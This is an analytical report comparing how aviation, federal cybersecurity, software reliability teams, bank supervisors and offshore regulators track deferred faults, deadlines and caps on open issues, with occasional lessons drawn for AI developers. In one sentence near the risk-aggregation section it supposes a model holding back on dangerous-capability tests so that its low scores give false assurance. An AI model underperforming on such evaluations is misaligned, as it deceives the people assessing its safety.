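Nobody can write an entry for every combination of deferred faults. For combinations without an entry, the FAA tells airlines only that their staff "should be aware" of how several deferrals can affect safety, including the possibility of another failure in the air. A supervisor should review the number of deferred items on each aircraft, but the circular gives no number at which the supervisor must act. The airline, the dispatcher and the captain therefore largely use their own judgement about how many deferred faults to accept, although each fault has a firm repair deadline.

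### What audits have found

The best figures on how airlines use the list come from *FAA's Oversight of American Airlines' Maintenance Programs* (2010), a report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The office investigated a complaint that American was deferring too much maintenance and found that the airline's open deferrals had risen from an average of 298 a day in 2004 to 394 a day in the first five months of 2008. The average per aircraft rose from 0.42 to 0.60, then fell back to 0.42 by November 2009.

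Even at the peak, the average aircraft had less than one open item, which suggests that repairs were generally getting done. This is a better record than the shuttle's backlog of waivers, but the comparison is rough because NASA's waivers often concerned designs it could not easily change, while an airline can usually replace a broken part. The averages also count open deferrals, not expired ones, so they cannot show how often American met its deadlines.

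An increase in deferrals does not necessarily make flying more dangerous, as the auditors acknowledged. It can mean that a fault affects a whole fleet, or that an airline is too short of money to do its maintenance. The FAA's inspectors could not tell what the increase at American meant, because they tracked the number of deferrals but did not analyse which parts were involved or why. They did not investigate the alleged abuse of the list, on the grounds that the complainant had supplied no data. They had also not inspected the airline's programme for using the list for almost seven years, though they were supposed to do so every five.

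Several of the documented violations concern which list entry the airline used more than whether it met the deadline. American itself reported at least 13 improper uses of the list from January 2007 onwards, including the deferral of a navigation component that the list did not cover. In April 2008 its mechanics found problems with an MD-80's air data computer, a repair that the airline could not defer. They recorded the automatic throttle as inoperative instead, and the aircraft made ten passenger flights, according to FlightGlobal. AviationPros reported another case, in which the FAA said that American had used the wrong provisions of its list for two MD-83s and flown them 58 times in violation of the rules. After a fault in part of its autopilot system, one of them made eight flights in airspace it should not have entered.

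It makes sense that the pressure would show up here, because a mechanic cannot easily change a three-day limit but can sometimes describe a fault so that it fits an entry with more generous terms. An honest mistake in diagnosis would look much the same in the records. These are also only the cases that somebody discovered or admitted, so they cannot show which kind of violation is most common.

Airlines can also break the conditions for deferring a repair before the repair is due. The FAA alleged that Centurion, a cargo airline, flew an MD-11 at least 12 times in a week without following the list's procedures for a fault in its fuel-quantity system, according to AviationPros. A check of expiry dates would not catch such a violation if it happened before the deadline.

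Weak FAA oversight remains a problem. In 2025 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that SkyWest, a US regional airline, was "inappropriately deferring maintenance for minimum equipment list items", as ch-aviation reported. The office added that FAA inspectors did not always recognise the airline's repeat violations. It also audited United and concluded that the FAA had too few staff to monitor the airline's large fleet effectively, and had sometimes improperly replaced on-site inspections with virtual ones, as Fortune (2026) reported. If an airline breaks the rules, the FAA may take years to notice.

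### A deferred repair at Dryden

An accident in Canada shows how a tolerable fault can become dangerous because of where an aircraft stops. On 10 March 1989, Air Ontario flight 1363 was due to stop at Dryden, in northern Ontario, on its way to Winnipeg. *The F-28 Program* (Moshansky, 1992), part of the report of the public inquiry Moshansky led, records that the airline had scheduled the Fokker F-28 jet even though its auxiliary power unit was not working. This small turbine supplies the compressed air that starts the main engines.

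The fault would have been an inconvenience at an airport with the right ground equipment, but Dryden had none. The pilots risked being stranded if they shut down both engines, so they left one running during the stop. Snow was settling on the wings, but operating instructions prohibited de-icing with an engine running. The pilots took off without de-icing, and the aircraft crashed just beyond the runway, killing 24 people.

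Moshansky described the case as a breakdown in operational control, the system by which an airline plans and monitors its flights. Dispatchers are supposed to consider an aircraft's faults together with the weather and the facilities at each stop. Freezing rain was forecast, and good operational control should have kept an F-28 without a working power unit away from an airport with no ground support.

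The Commission of Inquiry into the Air Ontario Crash at Dryden (1992) also named Canada's orders on minimum equipment lists among the areas where regulation was missing or needed strengthening. It called this concern "far from new", pointing to an earlier commission on aviation safety in 1981–82.

A shorter repair deadline might not have prevented the accident, because the danger came from a particular stop in particular weather and could have arisen on the first day of the deferral. The flight needed a restriction on where the aircraft could go and someone to apply it. The captain's right to refuse did not prevent the accident. Once the aircraft was at Dryden, refusing to take off could have stranded a full load of passengers, whereas a dispatcher could have changed the plan that morning with much less disruption.

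### What has to be known in advance

The list works because engineers know what most parts of an aircraft do. Some parts have more than one function, and the FAA treats these strictly. If a broken switch serves only the item that the airline is deferring, the airline can defer the switch too. But if a leaking air duct also supplies another system, the airline has to repair it, because the board that assessed the deferred item did not assess the loss of the other system.

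The same part can also matter more in one operation than in another. The airliner in the worked example could fly with one of its autopilots broken. The FAA (2026) proposed a $263,750 penalty against Southern Airways Express for allegedly making 29 commercial flights in a small Cessna with a malfunctioning autopilot, which was required equipment for those flights.

Mechanics also have to know which part has failed, because if they defer a symptom without finding its cause, the time limit may apply to the wrong part. In 2017 Allegiant Air asked the FAA whether it could switch off a working automatic reverse thrust system on its MD-80s when an engine's exhaust was too hot. The FAA replied that this would be improper unless that system was causing the heat, because there were other possible causes. The FAA (2019) later alleged that the airline had flown an aircraft on more than two dozen flights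 after improper engine maintenance.

Finally, the scheme assumes that a known repair will fix the problem. This is often untrue of puzzling test results from AI models and sometimes untrue of aircraft faults. In September 2007 an engine on an American Airlines MD-80 caught fire soon after take-off from St Louis. The engine had been hard to start, and mechanics had replaced its starter valve six times in the previous 13 days without fixing the fault, so a repair deadline would not have helped much. Investigators concluded that the fire could have been prevented if the airline's monitoring system had detected the repeated failures.

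## Registers and fix-by dates in information security

Information security has registers much like an airline's, but its deadlines have to change when the threat changes. An airline can set repair deadlines in advance because engineers know roughly how dangerous each fault is. The danger of a software flaw is harder to judge because it depends partly on whether attackers learn to use it, so a flaw that has done no harm for years can suddenly become an emergency.

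A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. When someone reports one in a widely used product, it usually gets a public identifier, called a CVE number, and the vendor writes a patch to fix it. An organisation that runs the product typically learns of the flaw from a tool that scans its machines for known vulnerabilities. Its staff decide how urgent the flaw is, test the patch, install it when they can interrupt the system, and scan again to check that the flaw is gone. A large organisation may have thousands of these jobs open at once.

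### The plan of action and milestones

US federal agencies list their unfixed weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones". The White House budget office set the format in a 2001 memo, and agencies still use much the same fields. The table shows how an agency might fill them in for an invented payroll system whose database no longer gets patches from its vendor.

| Field | What it records | Example |
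|---|---|---|
| Weakness | What is wrong and how the agency found out | Unsupported database, found in the annual assessment |
| Owner | The office that must fix it | Payroll systems branch |
| Resources | The money or staff needed | $180,000, not yet funded |
| Milestones | Steps along the way, each with a date | Choose a replacement by 31 March, finish testing by 30 June |
| Completion date | When the weakness should be gone | 30 September |
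| Status | Ongoing or completed, with any changes | Ongoing, testing now due 31 July |

The resources field has no equivalent in an airline's logbook. It exists because fixing many security weaknesses requires a budget more than a spare part, and a reader who sees "not yet funded" knows that the completion date means little. The milestones give early warning of a missed date, since an agency that has not chosen a new database by March is unlikely to be running one in September.

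Under the 2001 memo, agencies also could not change the original completion date. They had to record delays separately, so that readers could compare the original date with the latest one. An agency could mark a weakness as completed only after testing the fix. Auditors have since found overdue entries and entries that agencies closed too early.

The plan also affects whether the system may run. A senior official must sign an "authorization to operate" after reading the plan, a description of the system's protections and an assessor's report. The official decides whether the agency can tolerate the remaining risk. A system can therefore go into service with known weaknesses if the official has seen them. The official can attach conditions or an end date, and can withdraw the authorization if the agency doesn't keep to its plan.

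An airliner with an expired deferral cannot legally fly, but the payroll system keeps running after 30 September unless the official decides on withdrawal. Withdrawal would mean that nobody gets paid, so the threat is hard to carry out.

### Deadlines based on severity

Regulators limit how long the owner of a weakness can take to fix it, because owners who could put any completion date in their plans would have little pressure to act. The older way to set these limits is by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easy it is to exploit and how much damage could follow, and the score translates into a label from low to critical.

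FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US federal agencies, long based its time limits for fixing flaws on these severity labels. auditxyz's *Continuous Monitoring* lists them as 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 90 for moderate ones and 180 for low ones. A provider that missed a limit had to record the flaw in its plan of action and milestones, with a justification, a plan for fixing it and a new date.

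A severity score describes a flaw in general. It does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, or whether the affected machine is a public website or a test server in a locked room. FedRAMP has been replacing its time limits with ones that take more account of these differences. *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2025) first appeared on 10 September, and the final version becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026. Providers must now judge how badly a flaw could affect the agencies that use the service, whether attackers could likely exploit it, and whether they can reach it over the internet. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets the following limits for Class D services, which have the least time.

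| Potential impact on agencies | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| 4 | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| 3 | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| 2 | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

These limits are stricter than the old ones for the most severe flaws, but they leave more leeway than they seem to. The time limit starts when the provider evaluates the flaw, which may be some time after finding it. Within that limit, the provider only has to reduce the flaw to a lower impact rating, not remove it. It might do so within 12 hours by blocking some traffic, and would then presumably have the longer limit for the lower rating.

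The limits are also recommendations, which FedRAMP marks with the word "SHOULD". According to C-Suite Network, a provider that decides not to follow a recommendation must document the decision and its effects on customers. A missed limit therefore becomes a recorded exception that government customers can read.

One rule worth copying elsewhere requires providers to treat a failure in their process for finding and fixing flaws as a vulnerability, so a broken scanner goes on the register just like the flaws it is meant to find.

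FedRAMP is firmer with providers that ignore the new rules altogether. FedRAMP (2026) lets them stay certified until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan that every agency is told about, after which they lose their certification.

### Deadlines based on real attacks

The other way to set a date is to ask whether attackers are already using the flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, started a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in November 2021. According to *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a flaw is listed only if it has a CVE number, CISA has evidence that attackers have tried to exploit it, and a remedy exists. CISA justified the approach with a study which found that attackers had used less than 4 percent of all known flaws.

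Each entry in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue records the product, the date CISA added the flaw and the date by which federal agencies must deal with the flaw. The catalogue had more than 1,200 entries by March 2026, according to *KEVGraph* (2026). A binding directive issued with the catalogue gave agencies two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones, although Edwards found that from spring 2022 CISA mostly allowed three weeks. In some entries, CISA also tells agencies to stop using the product if no mitigation is available, as AI Analytics notes.

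CISA's directive required federal agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The Register reported that CISA had admitted some agencies missed deadlines.

By design, a deadline of this kind starts only after someone has been attacked, and it may start even later if CISA takes time to find out. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to measure how long attackers exploit flaws before a fix exists. They found that most of the recorded dates of exploitation were the dates on which a catalogue had listed the flaw, and more than a thousand fell on days when a catalogue was loading a backlog. Using a register to measure speed therefore requires checking what its dates refer to.

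The late start also limits what AI developers could borrow. They could reasonably give priority to weaknesses that people are already using to get past a model's safeguards. But if a weakness could let someone get help with a biological weapon, waiting for the first real case before starting the clock would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

### Three days

In June 2026, CISA's directive *BOD 26-04* replaced the one from 2021. CISA made the change partly because AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a vendor releases a patch. Attackers can work out what the flaw was by comparing the patched software with the old version.

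Agencies now have to answer four questions about each flaw. Is the affected machine exposed to the public internet? Is the flaw in the catalogue? Can an attacker automate every step of the attack? Would the attacker gain total or only partial control of the machine? CISA publishes the answers to the last three, so agencies have to work out only the first. This leaves local managers little room to argue that a flaw is less urgent than it looks.

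The answers lead to one of five deadlines, which Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out:

- Agencies have three days for a catalogued flaw that gives total control, and must also check whether an attacker has already got in.
- They have three days, without that check, for certain other dangerous combinations. One is a flaw on an exposed machine that attackers can exploit automatically to take total control, even if nobody is known to have done so.
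- Most other catalogued flaws, and some that are not in the catalogue, get 14 days.
- Lower-risk combinations get 60 days.
- A flaw that meets none of the four criteria can wait until the next system upgrade.

The deadline changes if the answers change. Taking a machine off the public internet can extend it, and a new catalogue entry can shorten it immediately. An airline's three-day limit, by contrast, stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the fleet.

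CISA wants a few flaws fixed quickly and lets many others wait. At one large agency that it analysed, 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Letting that 60 percent wait is a sensible way to free up staff, but "the next upgrade" sets no deadline, so an agency that keeps postponing the upgrade also postpones all the fixes that depend on it.

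It is too early to tell whether agencies can keep to the new limits, which they need not meet in every case until 7 December 2026. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, said on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Denis Calderone, an executive at the security firm Suzu Labs, asked who would make sure that agencies assess the risk instead of ticking a box, given deep cuts to CISA's budget and workforce (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*).

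The directive also reached private companies through FedRAMP, which had planned to make its new rules mandatory in June 2027. FedRAMP moved the date forward by about six months, saying that CISA would not accept slow adoption.

### The cost of patching quickly

In October 2026, AI helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the deadline on a Tuesday, when agencies had about two days left. The National Security Agency told organisations to patch immediately or go offline.

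On 17 November an internal network that the NSA uses for classified information went down. The agency said this happened during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said more specifically that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). CISA's directives do not cover national security systems, so the NSA probably hurried because of the threat itself rather than CISA's Thursday deadline.

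The other outages that month are weaker evidence against rushing fixes. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer, so that fix was hardly rushed. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. These cases suggest that changing a live system is risky whether or not the change is rushed. The NSA's outage is the only one that an official tied directly to urgent security patches.

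Organisations used to manage this risk by waiting. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls that as Chicago's chief information officer he would let patches "bake in" while others found out whether they broke anything. He thinks organisations can no longer do this. Microsoft alone fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in one month, and attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days.

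Waiting to install a patch also worked only because others installed it first. If every agency has the same three days to install it, a bad patch can fail everywhere at once, before anyone can warn the rest. An agency worried about this can sometimes take the machine off the public internet and test the patch under a longer deadline, but this helps little if the machine hosts its public website.

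### Exceptions that an executive has to sign

Some flaws cannot be fixed on time, either because the patch may break software that the organisation depends on or because there is no patch. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that CISA's guidance does not deal with flaws that have no patch.

Organisations usually handle such cases through a security exception. The team responsible for the system submits a written request identifying the requirement it cannot meet, the machines involved and the reason. The request also proposes a compensating measure, such as cutting the old payroll database off from the internet and letting only two other servers connect to it. A named executive then accepts the remaining risk in writing, and the exception gets an end date or a yearly review. The signature matters because the technicians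 who run the database did not decide to leave its replacement unfunded and should not have to answer for the result.

New York's cybersecurity regulation requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to encrypt private customer data. If a company decides that encrypting stored data is infeasible, it can protect the data in another way, but its chief information security officer (CISO) must approve the alternative in writing. The CISO must also review the feasibility of encryption and the effectiveness of the alternative "at least annually".

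This clause requires the company to check each year whether the original reason for the exception still holds, as well as whether the substitute works. A company that could not encrypt an old system in 2020, for example, may easily be able to encrypt its replacement. Many of NASA's shuttle waivers went years without either check.

The New York rule still does not make exceptions expire. If the officer forgets the review, the company has broken the regulation, but the exception remains in force. The same officer also approves and reviews the exception, much as Lawrence Mulloy both set and waived the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters. A security chief has less reason than a project manager to keep a system running, but still works for the company that wants the exception. The state once allowed similar exceptions for data sent over outside networks, but removed them when it amended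 the regulation in 2023.

If nobody can interpret a test result, an AI developer could treat it like a security flaw that has no patch. The developer would put a compensating measure in place, get an executive's signature and set a date to review the result again.

### How quickly organisations fix flaws

The best comparison of catalogued flaws with others comes from Edwards, who works for the security ratings company Bitsight. Edwards used data on more than a million organisations worldwide, which Bitsight scans from outside their networks. These organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a catalogued flaw and 621 days to fix any other.

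Part of that gap comes from the kind of flaw that gets into the catalogue. Nearly 60 percent of the catalogued flaws in Edwards' sample had critical severity scores, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Among critical flaws, organisations fixed the catalogued ones 2.6 times as fast as the others, and among high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast. There was almost no difference at medium severity. The catalogue also excludes flaws with no remedy, which would make fixes for its entries look faster even if the catalogue had no effect on what organisations did.

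Even so, organisations dealt with only 40 percent of catalogued flaws by CISA's deadline. For 16 flaws in the sample, no organisation met the deadline. One critical flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server affected about 6 percent of organisations, which met its three-week deadline only about 9 percent of the time.

These figures cover only about a fifth of the catalogue, and only systems that Bitsight could see from the internet. They also include some long-neglected machines, where a flaw may stay open for years. The later data below suggest that companies that pay for a scanner inside their own networks fix flaws faster, so 174 days is probably too high for a well-run organisation.

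### Was it the deadline or the attention?

CISA's deadlines bind only federal agencies, so their effect can be partly separated from other influences. Most of the organisations that Edwards studied had no obligation to CISA but still fixed catalogued flaws much faster than other flaws, which a binding deadline cannot explain. They may have been reacting to the catalogue, to news of the attacks or to the attacks themselves. They fixed flaws used for ransomware faster still, by about 2.5 times on average, which suggests that fear of a particular kind of harm has a large effect.

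Attention does not explain everything. Federal agencies fixed 63 percent more of the catalogued flaws on time than other organisations did, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. Agencies met one-week deadlines for critical flaws 53.6 percent of the time, compared with 34.2 percent for other organisations.

The 15-point difference is a rough estimate of what the obligation adds. It includes the effect of having to report to CISA, and federal agencies may have differed from other organisations before the catalogue existed. CISA credits the catalogue with much faster federal patching, according to SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative*, but CISA is judging its own programme, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with outside organisations. On these numbers, a binding date with no penalty seems to help noticeably but still leaves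 nearly half of the most urgent fixes late.

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that the 13,000 organisations it covered had fully fixed only 26 percent of catalogued flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted research by attackers, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline.

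A better explanation is that organisations have more flaws to fix. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records of fixes that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, each covering one flaw on one machine. The median time from detecting such a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, which is compatible with Verizon's 43 days if Verizon measured how long an organisation takes to fix a flaw on all its machines. But the number of catalogued flaws, counted once for each machine they were on, rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The share still open four weeks after CISA listed them rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, even though organisations closed more of them than ever before.

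Verizon's report tentatively suggested that these figures may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for fixing flaws, a limit on any process that depends on people to review and approve changes. Abbasi argues that only automated patching can close the gap. However, Qualys sells automated patching, and some of the increase may come from a longer catalogue or more customers, so the limit may be less absolute than he claims. The basic problem remains either way. In 2025 organisations patched 63.7 million of these flaws before CISA listed them, 30 percent more than the year before, but the share patched that early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent.

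## Limits on the total number of open issues

A deadline limits how long each exception stays open, but not how many an organisation opens, so software flaws could pile up even while organisations closed record numbers of them. Similarly, an airline can meet every repair deadline on an aircraft that always has several things broken. A cap limits how many issues can be open at once.

### How large the pile gets

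Suppose a company opens 10 exceptions a month and closes each one after six months. In a year it opens 120 exceptions, which stay open for a combined 720 months. Dividing by 12 months gives an average of 60 exceptions open at a time. If the company closed each exception after one month, the combined time would be 120 months and the average would be 10. Some exceptions stay open past the end of the year, but this matters less over longer periods.

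Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) makes the same argument in general terms and arrives at the formula L = λW, where L is the average number of open issues, λ (lambda) is the number opened per month and W is the average number of months each stays open. The formula is named after John Little, who wrote a paper on queues in 1961 and looked back on the formula's uses in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011).

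Little's law holds regardless of the order in which items leave. The paper *Little's Law* illustrates this with a wine cellar whose owner need not drink the oldest bottle first. A company could keep its average closing time short by quickly closing easy new exceptions while a few hard ones stay open for years. A cap on the total would not reveal those old exceptions, so it cannot replace deadlines.

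The formula assumes that exceptions close about as fast as they open. AllAboutLean's *Little's Law* warns that the formula no longer gives the right waiting time if exceptions open faster than they close. A company that opens 10 exceptions a month and closes eight has 24 more open after a year.

If a company's open exceptions would exceed its cap, it has to open fewer or close them faster. With a limit of 30 and an average of six months to close each exception, the company can open only five a month. To keep opening 10 a month, it has to cut the average to three months.

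### How small risks add up

Each exception may look acceptable by itself. If n exceptions are independent and each has a probability p of causing an accident within a year, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses a p of 1 percent and assumes that the number of open exceptions stays constant all year. It also shows the number of pairs of exceptions.

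| Open exceptions | Chance of at least one accident in a year | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 45 |
| 60 | 45% | 1,770 |
| 120 | 70% | 7,140 |

A manager may approve a sixtieth exception because it carries only a 1 percent risk of an accident. Even if that estimate is correct, the company now has about a 45 percent chance of at least one accident, assuming the other 59 exceptions carry the same risk and the risks are independent.

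The pairs matter because exceptions can interact. The broken power unit at Dryden, for example, became dangerous in combination with the airport and the weather. The formula leaves out such combinations, so it can understate the danger. Going from 10 open exceptions to 60 raises the number of pairs about 39-fold, from 45 to 1,770. Most pairs are harmless, but nobody is likely to check them all.

Shared causes change this calculation. If all 60 exceptions would lead to an accident only in the same rare event, the chance of at least one accident could be as low as 1 percent, but that event would make them all fail together. The risk estimates can also share a cause. If the same optimistic team judged every risk to be 1 percent when the true figure was 3 percent, the chance of at least one accident with 60 open exceptions would be 84 percent. AI developers could easily face this problem. If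 a model held back on several tests of dangerous skills, its low scores would all be wrong for the same reason and would not be separate evidence of safety.

The formula is therefore better for showing why a total matters than for calculating where to set the limit.

### Error budgets

Some software companies have a limit on accumulated failure that stops new releases. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, sets out a sample policy from Google for an imaginary service that lets phone users play a game together. It works like this:

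1. The company sets a reliability target, for example that the service will handle 99.9 percent of requests successfully over four weeks.
2. The remaining 0.1 percent is the error budget. If the service receives 1,000,000 requests in that time, 1,000 of them may fail.
3. The team keeps track of how much of the budget it has spent. After 420 failures, in an example from Real Python's *error budget*, it has spent 42 percent and has 580 failures left.
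4. If failures over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes and releases except top-priority emergency fixes and security fixes.
5. Releases resume once the service is back within its target, which can happen simply because the bad days are now more than four weeks old.

If the company measures time instead of requests, 0.1 percent of four weeks is about 40 minutes of complete outage.

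Stopping releases is a sensible response because, by Thurgood's figure, changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages. It also gives the people who want new features a reason to care about reliability, although the policy states that the halt is not meant as a punishment. A single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget requires a review and at least one top-priority fix, so the team has to act well before the budget runs out.

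Under the policy's escape clauses, a team that has exceeded its budget can keep working on new features if a company-wide network fault was to blame, or if another team's service caused the failures and that team has frozen its own releases. It can also do so if the failures affected only testers, or if the count included errors that no user experienced. As written, these clauses excuse the team from extra reliability work but do not lift the freeze on releases. Disputes about the calculation or the required response go to the chief technology officer, who could presumably lift the freeze.

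Google Cloud describes a looser arrangement. In its example, one outage uses 70 percent of a 30-day budget, and ordinary errors take the total over the limit. The reliability engineers can still declare the service back within target if they judge that kind of fault rare enough or well enough mitigated. Releases then continue, because the policy "errs on the side of development velocity". NASA's managers made similar judgements about O-ring damage, though a failed web request is much easier to recover from than a failed O-ring.

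An error budget suits failures that are frequent, small and easy to count. An AI developer might set one for how often a filter wrongly blocks harmless requests. It could not reasonably set one for how often a model helps someone build a biological weapon, because a single failure could be catastrophic. For rare and severe harms, an organisation has to limit the number of open issues instead, which requires someone to find and record them.

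### Thirty-one findings at Silicon Valley Bank

US bank supervisors already keep this kind of count. When Federal Reserve examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is more urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank must fix the weakness but can keep operating while it does, so each finding works like a deferral.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank had invested much of a surge in deposits in long-term securities while interest rates were low, and these lost value when rates rose. Many of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, and customers rushed to withdraw them.

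The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision counted 54 findings issued to the bank and its parent company since 2019. When the bank failed, 31 were still open, which the Federal Reserve (2023) said was triple the average for peer banks when it published the review. The oldest dated from June 2019, but 16 were from the bank's last ten months, so the number of open findings was high partly because examiners had recently looked harder.

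The examiners could see how many issues were open, but the number did not trigger any action. Consequences depended on the bank's ratings, which were a matter of judgement. In late 2021 examiners considered rating its governance as deficient but decided they did not yet have enough evidence, partly because another team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months before. Federal Reserve Board staff granted a waiver that delayed the rating while the examiners gathered more, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. The downgrade came in August 2022. It created a presumption that supervisors would take informal enforcement action, but the enforcement agreement was still a draft when the bank failed almost seven months later.

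A fixed limit on open findings would have spared examiners the argument about whether they had enough evidence. But it might have taken effect too late to prevent the main damage, because the bank had bought the securities while rates were low, before examiners issued more than half of the open findings.

Newell (2023), in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell*, told a congressional hearing that only six of the 31 findings directly concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers wanted it, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. Thirteen concerned information technology and security. Newell, a bank lawyer and fellow at the Bank Policy Institute who was speaking personally, argued that the long, poorly prioritised list probably distracted managers from the risks that mattered. His argument benefits from hindsight, as he partly acknowledged, and weak governance can cause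 many apparently unrelated findings. Even so, this mix of findings is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the total as a measure of danger.

The bank also had its own limits on interest-rate risk, which it had breached on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its model's assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. A cap on total risk gives little protection if the organisation it applies to can change how the total is calculated.

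### Overdue maintenance offshore

Offshore oil and gas operators measure their backlogs in hours of work. The most serious backlog is work on safety-critical equipment, which prevents major accidents or limits the damage they cause. Energy Voice reported that Apache had 25,800 overdue hours of work on safety and environmentally critical equipment across seven UK installations, or about 14 years of work for one person. For more than 6,000 of those hours, Apache had not assessed the risk of leaving the work undone.

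Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) served Apache with an improvement notice, a formal order to fix the problem. It also criticised the 17,800-hour backlog on EnQuest's Magnus platform, the largest for any single installation in documents that Energy Voice obtained. The regulator wrote to operators asking for their current position and plans, and scheduled inspections. Its inspectors score how well operators manage critical equipment, including backlogs, from 10 (exemplary) to 60 (unacceptable), according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*.

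These measures put pressure on operators, but none sets a number of overdue hours at which production must stop. The industry adopted a strategy for reducing backlogs and some operators improved, but HSE's energy director, Samantha Peace, described "extremely worrying" cases of others getting worse, Energy Voice reported. An HSE board member said that backlogs had peaked after the pandemic and never returned to their earlier level, according to Energy Voice. Upstream's *Disaster advisor calls on UK offshore operators to be transparent on safety* (2025) attributed much of the increase to restrictions on how many people could work offshore.

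Australia's regulator, NOPSEMA, began monitoring maintenance more closely in 2020, when operators were deferring work because of the pandemic and low oil prices. It treats a deferral as unacceptable once equipment has deteriorated enough to endanger workers or the environment, or can no longer be removed safely. This test is sensible for a single pump or valve, but every item on a platform could pass it and the total backlog could still be enormous.

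A cap in hours would be difficult to apply fairly. *Tackling the backlog* (Offshore Engineer, 2016) said the industry had no consistent way to measure overdue work. It added that some operators were thought to be cautious and to report more critical work than they needed to. A regulator that simply compared totals might therefore penalise the more honest company. Hours also measure labour rather than danger. Replacing a gas leak sensor might take two hours, while repainting a corroded walkway might take 200.

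### Weighting by severity

The obvious objection to a cap is that it counts a missing document and a shortage of cash as one item each, so an organisation over its limit has a reason to close the easy items first and leave the dangerous ones open. Bowman (2026), who heads the Federal Reserve's bank supervision, told Congress in *Statement by Michelle W. Bowman* that many of its old findings concerned procedures or documentation and posed no threat to a bank's safety. She was defending a policy of issuing fewer findings, but the objection does not depend on that policy.

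A count of open issues can also include problems that somebody has already fixed. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up on Safety* (2026) examined six findings from reviews that covered several banks at once. Supervisors closed five of them only several months after the bank had submitted its evidence, often because they waited for the next annual review. The sample is tiny, but by Little's law, time spent waiting for a check raises the number of open issues just as repair time does. A separate count for issues awaiting a check would be fairer, provided that the check still happens.

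The usual way to account for severity is to give each issue a weight. A company might give a critical issue 20 points, a serious one five and a minor one a single point, and stop releases above 60 points. It could then have 60 minor issues open, but only three critical ones. But closing 20 minor issues would make room for another critical one, so the company would also need a separate, much lower limit on critical issues.

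US bank regulators have taken a simpler approach by setting a minimum severity for listed findings. In 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing every open safety finding, and it is closing those that fall below its new standard or downgrading them to non-binding observations, according to its *Supervisory Developments*. Two other regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, adopted a rule in August that generally reserves findings for imprudent practices that could reasonably be expected to materially harm a bank's finances if they continued. The rule took effect on 2 November, as Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains. OCC's *Bulletin 2026-40* (2026) allows examiners to consider several practices together, so small problems that add up may still qualify. Critics warned that the rule would make it harder to act against banks that take excessive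 risks, Banking Dive reported. The shorter lists may be easier to use, as NASA's was after it cut thousands of shuttle waivers, but downgrading a finding does not fix the underlying problem.

Weighting also depends on judging severity correctly. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings were already divided into two levels of severity, with 12 in the urgent class. Newell pointed out that only two of those 12 concerned liquidity. The single finding on interest-rate risk was in the less urgent class, so a weighted total would have counted it less than an urgent finding about managing IT assets.

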